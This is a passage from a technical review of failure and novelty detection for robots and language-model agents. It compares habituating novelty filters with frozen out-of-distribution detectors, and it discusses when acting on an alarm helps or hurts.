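Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as folding a rope into a pretzel. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. Both scores add up over a short window. The table compares different ways of combining and calibrating them:

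| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring only one high score catches every failure because it flags almost every run. The results in the first row are also somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the same five tasks.

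*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a method that instead monitors the policy's internal activity. MIND splits this activity into features that correspond to concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A simple classifier learns from successful and failed runs how the features behave before a failure. If the gripper is about to close but the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is inactive, MIND can report that the policy is closing it too early.

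With one policy in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures, flagged 3% of successful runs and detected failures a median of 10 steps after the run went wrong. A classifier that used all the internal activity caught 95%, flagged 6% and took 25 steps. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and flagged one of 8 successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%. In a cup-stacking task, MIND missed every failure that involved the first cup, because the operator stopped those runs before they reached any state it had learned to recognise.

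A robot may fail without observing anything unfamiliar or moving erratically, for example by continuing to push against a closed drawer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which has one detector for erratic behaviour and another, based on a vision-language model, for lack of progress. Raising an alarm when either detector triggers covers more kinds of failure but can also produce more false alarms than using one detector alone.

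High scores for failure prediction can be misleading if failed runs last longer than successful ones. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of simulated runs in which every failure ended at the time limit, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. A monitor that measured the time since the arm last moved appreciably scored 0.98 over whole runs but only 0.64 over their early part, when a warning would be most useful.

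### Changing the rules of Monopoly

The faults in these tests come from lists that a detector's designers can study in advance. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to test agents on changes their designers had not anticipated, so in its SAIL-ON programme one group of researchers built the agents and another secretly chose the changes.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly version, which runs on a simulator called GNOME. An agent plays a tournament against three opponents that do not adapt. The first games follow the usual rules. From some point on, every game contains a change, such as three to five dice instead of two. The agent's designers do not know when the change will begin. In a 40-game tournament, it might begin at game 10.

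The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, which shows whether and how quickly it detected the change. The organisers also compare its share of wins before and after the change. They look separately at the last games of the tournament, after the agent has had a chance to adapt.

Detecting a novelty and adapting to it can be hard for different reasons. In Monopoly, players may normally build on a property only if they own every property of that colour, so if Boardwalk gets a colour of its own, its owner can build there immediately. The new colour is easy to spot, but the agent benefits only if it works out what the colour allows. A biased die is much harder to spot. If it shows a six a quarter of the time, 80 rolls will produce about 20 sixes, compared with about 13 for a fair die, a difference of only two standard deviations.

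The share of wins is also a noisy measure. For an agent that wins half the time, the share over nine games has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so the organisers run several tournaments for each change. Kejriwal and Thomas describe the protocol but do not report how well the competing agents did.

### Terminal agents in a changed environment

Terminal agents are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how these agents cope when the computer behaves unexpectedly. Their program, AGNI, starts from a task that GPT-5.5 has solved and looks for something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a folder. It then changes only that, leaving the instructions and grading the same. It keeps the new version only if the original solution fails and GPT-5.5 can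 still find another.

The main measure is the adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones. The table shows five of the seven models on the largest set, which had 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
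| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. For example, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and much worse after them. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because AGNI discarded any changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

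Singh and colleagues also tested instructions that stated the change but not how to deal with it. These recovered an average of 72% of the adaptation gap. A step-by-step analysis suggests that failure to notice the changes does not fully explain the gap. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker agents more often repeated the command that had failed.

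A detector that only reported "something has changed" would therefore have given Grok-4.20 little new information. A description of the change would have been more useful. The analysis covered only changed tasks, so it does not show how often agents infer a change when there is none.

### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as

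change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervening helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention prevents, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

A small model trained to predict when language-model agents would fail reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. In a pilot study on simulated household tasks, they rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed but caused 56% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, so intervening should help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. About 89% did, and in the full test the success rate rose by up to 2.8 percentage points.

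Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made a similar calculation for a simulated robot arm. When an alarm stopped a run, the robot reset the scene and started again. They assumed that a reset was equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Stopping a failing run early saved 87 steps on average, or 0.09 resets. Interrupting a good run lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so one false alarm cancelled out the savings from 14 correct ones.

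In 100 runs, the monitor stopped about 12 of 14 failures, which saved 1.1 resets in total. A false-alarm rate of 1.0%, or less than one false alarm among the 86 successes, would cancel that saving. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even for a perfect detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing of false alarms.

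This result assumes that failures only waste time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping the robot prevented that damage, the same calculation would give a maximum acceptable false alarm rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using.

Restarting is much easier for software. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs of language-model agents and uses 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens (units of text) at a false alarm rate of 5%. But a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts.

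### Choosing a response

A robot has gentler options than starting again:

| Response | When it helps | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Harm depends on speed | Lost time |
| Switch to a safe controller | The controller still works in the new conditions | An interrupted task |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait | Waiting time and the person's attention |
| Gather information | A harmless test can reveal the cause | A few extra actions |
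| Learn | The new situation is safe and likely to recur | Wasted training, or a distorted model |

Slowing down after one alarm delays the robot only a little, but frequent false alarms can delay it a lot. If the robot slowed down for 20 steps after every alarm and the detector flagged 5% of normal steps at random, the robot would drive slowly 64% of the time.

A safe controller may depend on a condition that has changed. For example, an emergency stop that works on a dry floor could make a robot skid on a wet one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed recovery routine in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back. With one policy, the number of failures that were still recoverable at some point rose from 14 to 33 out of 66. With a deliberately weakened policy, it fell from 51 to 41 out of 87. Using this routine instead of a reset reduced the overall penalty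 for alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not clearly make any monitor worthwhile with the two strongest policies.

The same monitor can be useful if the robot asks a person whether a run is failing. In 100 runs, the robot arm would ask about 18 questions, 12 of them about real failures. If the person always judged correctly and reset only the failing runs, asking would be worthwhile as long as each question took less than about 57 steps of robot time, or a little over half a typical successful run.

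Gathering information is a good response to the wet floor. The robot can brake gently at low speed and compare the result with its dynamics model, so a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds. The terminal agents that adapted best also spent more time investigating, taking 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals. But a test can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is at the top of a ramp.

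Learning on the spot is the riskiest response if the alarm is correct, because the detector may learn to treat a hazard as normal. Designers can instead train the agent on many changes beforehand. Singh and colleagues replaced half of a small model's training tasks with changed versions of other tasks. The model's success rate on new changed tasks rose from 11% to 28%, while its rate on the original tasks stayed at about 56%.

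## Habituation and out-of-distribution detection on the same stream

An invented sensor stream shows how differently the two kinds of detector behave. A patrol robot takes ten readings a second and passes each to both detectors. One is a habituating filter that uses Stanley's equation, the Manchester constants and an alarm threshold of 0.5. The other is a frozen out-of-distribution (OOD) detector whose threshold flags 5% of familiar readings. Both have learned the robot's usual route.

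A leaking drum then appears and stays in view for 500 readings, or 50 seconds. Suppose the filter adds a new node for the drum and the frozen detector classifies it as OOD. Later, a trolley that both detectors were trained on returns after a minute out of view.

| Part of the stream | Habituating filter | Frozen detector |
|---|---|---|
| Drum, readings 1 to 3 | Flags (1.00, 0.74, 0.55) | Flags |
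| Drum, readings 4 to 500 | Silent (0.42, falling to 0.05) | Flags |
| Trolley after a minute away | Flags about three readings if it has forgetting, otherwise silent | Silent |

The filter's alarm lasts 0.3 seconds, so a person could easily miss it. The frozen detector flags the drum for as long as it is there, but its 500 flags are not independent, because successive readings of one drum are nearly identical. A detector that misses the first reading will probably miss the rest. A miss rate of 33% on a benchmark could therefore mean that one hazard in three goes unflagged for the whole 50 seconds.

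Only a filter that forgets responds to the trolley. In the version Marsland and colleagues built, a fully habituated node recovers past 0.5 after 62 readings without use, or about six seconds here. The filter does not store positions, so it would not respond if the robot had passed another trolley elsewhere five seconds earlier.

### Alarm load

The robot takes 36,000 readings an hour. If nearly all of them are familiar, a false alarm rate of 5% produces 1,800 false alarms an hour.

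A filter that forgets could do even worse. Suppose the robot completes a lap every minute and passes 20 different objects, each in view for only a few readings. Each object is novel again by the next lap and sets off about three flags, for a total of 3,600 an hour. Keeping a fully habituated object below 0.5 for a minute would require a forgetting constant of about 980 instead of 100. The drum would then also stay familiar for a minute after someone removed it, so the filter would not flag it if it returned within that time.

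### Point by point

| | Habituating filter | Frozen OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The agent's own experience, often recent | A fixed training set |
| Repetition | The response fades | The response stays the same |
| Absence | The response recovers if the filter forgets | No effect |
| Labels | None | Class labels if the score uses a classifier, otherwise none |
| Output | How often, and perhaps how recently, the agent has met similar inputs | How unlike the training data the input is, or how unsure the classifier is |
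| Success | Flagging each new thing early, then stopping | Separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones in any order |

Marsland and colleagues saw the first difference as an advantage. A growing network without habituation treats something as new only if it has never encountered it before, whereas their filter could respond to things not seen "in the current context". Neither kind of detector needs labelled examples of hazards.

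Neither output is a probability of danger. The filter's value of 0.55 means only that the drum's node has already won twice. Pitonakova and Bullock point out that it is also unclear how much confidence to place in a single novelty report, and they suggest basing confidence on how many readings the detector has flagged recently. For the drum, the filter flags three of the first ten readings and none of the next ninety, so this measure of confidence falls while the evidence that something is there grows. The measure better suits the frozen detector, which flags every reading.

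### Why shuffled data cannot score a habituating filter

AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Using it assumes that an input should get the same score whenever it arrives, but a habituating filter is designed to lower an input's score as that input repeats.

Suppose every familiar reading has a novelty value of 0.10. The drum's value exceeds this for its first ten readings and stays below it for the other 490. The filter's AUROC is therefore 10/500, or 0.02, although it flagged the drum immediately. The same filter would have had an AUROC of 1.0 if the drum had been removed after ten readings, so the measure mostly reflects how long the drum stayed.

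Shuffling makes the problem worse because it changes the values. If the 500 drum readings are spread evenly among 9,500 familiar ones, the drum appears once every 20 readings. With the Manchester forgetting constant, its node then recovers to about 0.48 before each appearance, instead of settling at 0.05. If the gaps are random, a longer gap than usual would take the node back over the alarm threshold. A shuffled test would therefore measure how the filter responds to a drum that keeps vanishing and returning. The frozen detector gives each reading the same score whether or not the readings are shuffled.

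A habituating filter needs a test that keeps the stream in order and counts each new object once. Five measures would cover most of what a designer needs to know:

| Measure | Filter that forgets, on the drum | Frozen detector, on the drum |
|---|---|---|
| First-encounter detection: is there a flag before the object leaves? | Yes | Yes |
| Delay before the first flag | None | None |
| Repeats before silence | 3 readings | Never silent |
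| Recovery: absence needed before a new flag | 62 readings | None |
| False alarms per hour on familiar readings | Depends on the route | 1,800 |

Pitonakova and Bullock measure the first and third, counting encounters instead of readings. They also report the false discovery rate, the share of reports that are false. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, described in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015), scores detectors on labelled streams and rewards early detection, few false alarms and automatic adaptation. These criteria suit a habituating filter better than AUROC does, but they do not include recovery.

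The right number of repeats depends on the task, so the designer should choose a target before the test. The sample size is the number of objects, however many readings each one produces. A filter that detects 18 of 20 new objects could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%.

### Detectors that grow more suspicious

Many recent OOD detectors update a small memory during use but leave the main model unchanged. Whether they resemble habituation depends on what the memory stores.

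Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, store suspects. Their detector, also called OODD, starts with a fixed dictionary of features from familiar images and adds a second dictionary for the most unfamiliar-looking inputs it meets. The score is

S = (similarity to familiar features) − (similarity to stored suspects)

and a low score means unfamiliar. The second term uses the fifth most similar suspect, so a single odd image has little influence.

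If an image of the drum has a similarity of 0.4 to the familiar features and 0.3 to the fifth-closest suspect, its score is 0.1. Once the memory holds five nearly identical images of the drum, the similarity to the fifth-closest suspect rises to about 1 and the score drops to about −0.6. The detector therefore responds more strongly to an unfamiliar input when it is repeated, which is the opposite of habituation.

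This helps a great deal when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the miss rate on such images was 25%, compared with 54% for a frozen nearest-neighbour detector. On images closer to the familiar classes, the improvement was much smaller, with a miss rate of 57% compared with 61% for the frozen detector.

The order of the stream matters here too. Yang and colleagues presented three sets of unfamiliar images one after another, in three different orders. The table shows each set's miss rate according to when it came:

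| Unfamiliar images | Shown first | Shown second | Shown third | Without OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.3% | 42.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Places | 50.6% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| House numbers | 8.1% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 51.8% |

Every set did best when it came first, probably because the memory holds a fixed number of suspects, 512 in the CIFAR-100 experiments, and admits a new one only if it looks more unfamiliar than the least unfamiliar one stored. Extreme early suspects can therefore keep milder later ones out. Stored suspects don't expire with time, so this memory has no equivalent of spontaneous recovery. The program also updated its memory in batches of 512 images. At ten readings a second, a robot would take longer to collect one batch than the drum stays in view, so it would need much smaller batches.

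*TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to vision-language models. For every familiar class, it keeps an adjustable phrase that represents something unfamiliar. When a basic detector labels an image as unfamiliar, training moves these phrases closer to the image, and a memory bank stores the phrases furthest from the familiar class names. Later images that resemble a stored phrase are rated as more unfamiliar. The average miss rate on four standard test sets was 12.5%, compared with 42.8% for a frozen detector that uses only the class names.

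If a memory of suspects stores a familiar image by accident, similar familiar images look more suspicious and are more likely to be stored too. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the suspects into confident and doubtful cases and moving the phrases away from the doubtful ones. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by keeping what the detector learns about unfamiliar images separate from its representation of the familiar classes.

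A patrol could make such mistakes common. TTL sets its threshold to divide the scores into two groups with as little variation within each group as possible. This works if the stream contains plenty of both familiar and unfamiliar images. If every image is familiar and the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold falls in the middle, and the program labels half of the images unfamiliar.

### Detectors that get used to things

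*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for medical image classifiers that stores inputs that look familiar. For each class, it keeps up to 100 recent images to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.7. It measures how far a new image is from the average of each class's stored images and combines this distance with the classifier's uncertainty.

An unfamiliar image that the classifier labels with low confidence never enters the memory, so repeating it should change its score very little. But an image misclassified with high confidence does enter. If the classifier assigns the drum to a familiar class with a probability of 0.9, for example, images of the drum will have replaced everything stored for that class after 100 readings. The distance then falls almost to zero, which means the detector has habituated to the hazard.

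This is a realistic risk, because PROTON's main purpose is to catch images that mislead a confident classifier. In the main test, these were eye scans from a wide-field camera, and PROTON raised the AUROC for them from 42% to 66%. But when the share of familiar images in the stream fell from 90% to 10%, the AUROC fell from 67% to 51%. Wide-field scans entering the memory could explain part of this decline, though PROTON also had fewer familiar images to learn from. Das and colleagues found that results varied by less than two points across five random orders, but random orders rarely contain a long run of the same thing, so this does not show what would happen with the drum.

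*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) presents AnDri, the modern method most similar to a habituating filter with forgetting. AnDri is designed for measurements over time and stores typical patterns, such as the shape of a heartbeat at rest. Each pattern has one threshold for how closely new data must match it and another for how often it must have occurred recently to remain active. The anomaly score of new data is its distance to the closest active pattern.

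An unfamiliar pattern that recurs often enough within a short period becomes normal, so the response to it falls. If the pattern then stops appearing, the program deactivates it, and it can count as an anomaly again when it returns. One of the paper's examples is heavy summer rain in Wabush, Newfoundland, which is rare over the whole record but normal in August. The main difference from Stanley's equation is that a pattern is either active or inactive, so familiarity does not build up gradually.

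Park and colleagues argue that deactivation keeps occasional anomalies from becoming part of the normal model. Deactivation protects less well against the drum, which produces the same readings continuously. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a recurring anomaly can look like the start of a new normal pattern, and that this ambiguity is unavoidable whenever anomalies and real changes occur together.

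Other detectors combine these approaches. The method in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) stores familiar and unfamiliar examples as both text and images. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) also keeps two memories, but fills them with borderline cases, whereas OODD keeps the most extreme suspected outliers. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes a detector for tabular data that retrains on new, unlabelled data. It is meant to accept changes in normal data while keeping anomalies out of the training.

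A person can also decide what becomes familiar to a detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that learn new classes in stages. A class counts as OOD until the classifier trains on labelled examples of it, and as familiar from then on. The drum would therefore still count as OOD after 500 unlabelled sightings.

These classifiers tend to flag classes they learned long ago as novel, much as the forgetful Manchester robot flagged the closed door. This is a fault in a classifier, because a learned class should stay familiar permanently. Udayangani and colleagues reduce the problem by making the classifier respond to a narrower range of features for older classes, which separates those classes more sharply from similar unfamiliar inputs.

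| Detector | What its memory stores | Response to a repeated unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| OODD | Features of suspects | Rises |
| TTL | Phrases learned from suspects | Rises |
| PROTON | Images classified with confidence | Nearly constant, but falls if the classifier is confidently wrong |
| AnDri | Patterns that recur often | Falls, and can return after an absence |
| Continual learning | Classes learned from labels | Falls only after labelled training |

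A rising response suits a detector meant to find every example of something unfamiliar, such as scans of a new disease early in an epidemic. It would not reduce repeated alarms on a patrol.

### Direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have tested a habituating filter against a modern out-of-distribution score on the same stream. *Vision-Based Novelty Detection Using Deep Features and Evolved Novelty Filters* (Contreras-Cruz, Ramirez-Paredes and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. In that study, a drone flew the same outdoor route several times while a person, a tyre or some brown boxes appeared along the way. The researchers compared a Grow When Required network, which habituates, with SECoS, a growing network that flags images it cannot reconstruct.

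Both networks received the same image features. The best ones came from MobileNetV2, a neural network trained on ImageNet photos, so the study combined a habituating network with the kind of features that modern OOD detectors use. It scored both networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels. The choice of features affected the score far more than the choice of detector. With MobileNetV2 features, the habituating network averaged 0.82 over seven tests and SECoS averaged 0.83. With simple colour features, the habituating network's average fell to 0.07.

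These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the program tuned each detector on another flight past the same new objects. They also measure habituation poorly, because the study counted every frame separately and a new object was typically in view for about 30 frames. A filter that flagged the first three frames and then stopped would have found the object but scored only 10% on those 30 frames.

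Earlier comparisons have similar limits. Contreras-Cruz and colleagues review one study in which the Grow When Required network did better than a Hopfield network and another in which it did worse than a nearest-neighbour detector. The second result is relevant because some current OOD detectors also use nearest neighbours, but the detector in that study used colours and textures instead of deep-network features. In *Visual Attention and Novelty Detection*, Nehmzow and Vieira Neto again compared the Grow When Required network with incremental principal component analysis, this time using image patches whose size adjusted automatically.

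### A frozen alarm with a habituating attention signal

Since the two detectors answer different questions, a robot could run both. The frozen detector would control the alarm, and the habituating filter would decide where the robot looks:

| Frozen detector | Habituating filter | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | High | Something unfamiliar has just appeared | Alert a person and look closer |
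| Flags | Low | Something unfamiliar is still there, or resembles something the robot is used to | Keep the alarm on |
| Silent | High | A familiar kind of thing has returned | Look closer and log it |
| Silent | Low | Nothing has changed | Carry on |

The drum would trigger one alert and an alarm that stays on until someone clears it. The trolley would get a second look but would not trigger an alert. PROTON offers some indirect support for combining two signals. Its distance and uncertainty scores together distinguished three kinds of unfamiliar image with an average F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. For example, a scan that is far from the stored images but gets a confident classification probably needs retaking with the usual camera.

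The filter must not be able to suppress the alarm. If the robot alerted a person only when both signals were high, most random false alarms would disappear, because they would fall on nodes that had already habituated. But a leak that looked like a familiar puddle would never cause an alert. It is safer to alert a person once for every new alarm, whatever the filter's value.

The frozen detector must then produce far fewer than 1,800 false alarms an hour. One option is to require five flagged readings in a row, which delays the alarm for the drum by less than half a second. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 90 hours.

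Real false alarms are not independent. If the frozen detector always flags a glass door as unfamiliar, a robot that passes the door once a minute will raise 60 false alarms an hour. The filter can mark these alarms as repeats so that a person can review them as a group. Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, describe a system for industrial data in which analysts review whole episodes and adjust how the detectors combine their scores. They tested it on 260,000 events with three anomalous episodes. A detector that flagged 5% of normal events would have raised about 13,000 false alarms on that stream. Three episodes are too few to estimate a detection rate, since detecting all three would still be compatible with a true rate of about 30%.

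Grouping can also hide a real hazard. If one appears beside the glass door and activates the same node, the robot will group it with the false alarms. Adding the robot's position to the filter's input would not separate the hazard from the false alarms, because both are in the same place.

Nobody appears to have tested this design as a whole. The robot would also need fixed alarms for known dangers and a check on the effects of its actions, because both detectors can miss a leak that was present during training or a wet floor that looks dry.
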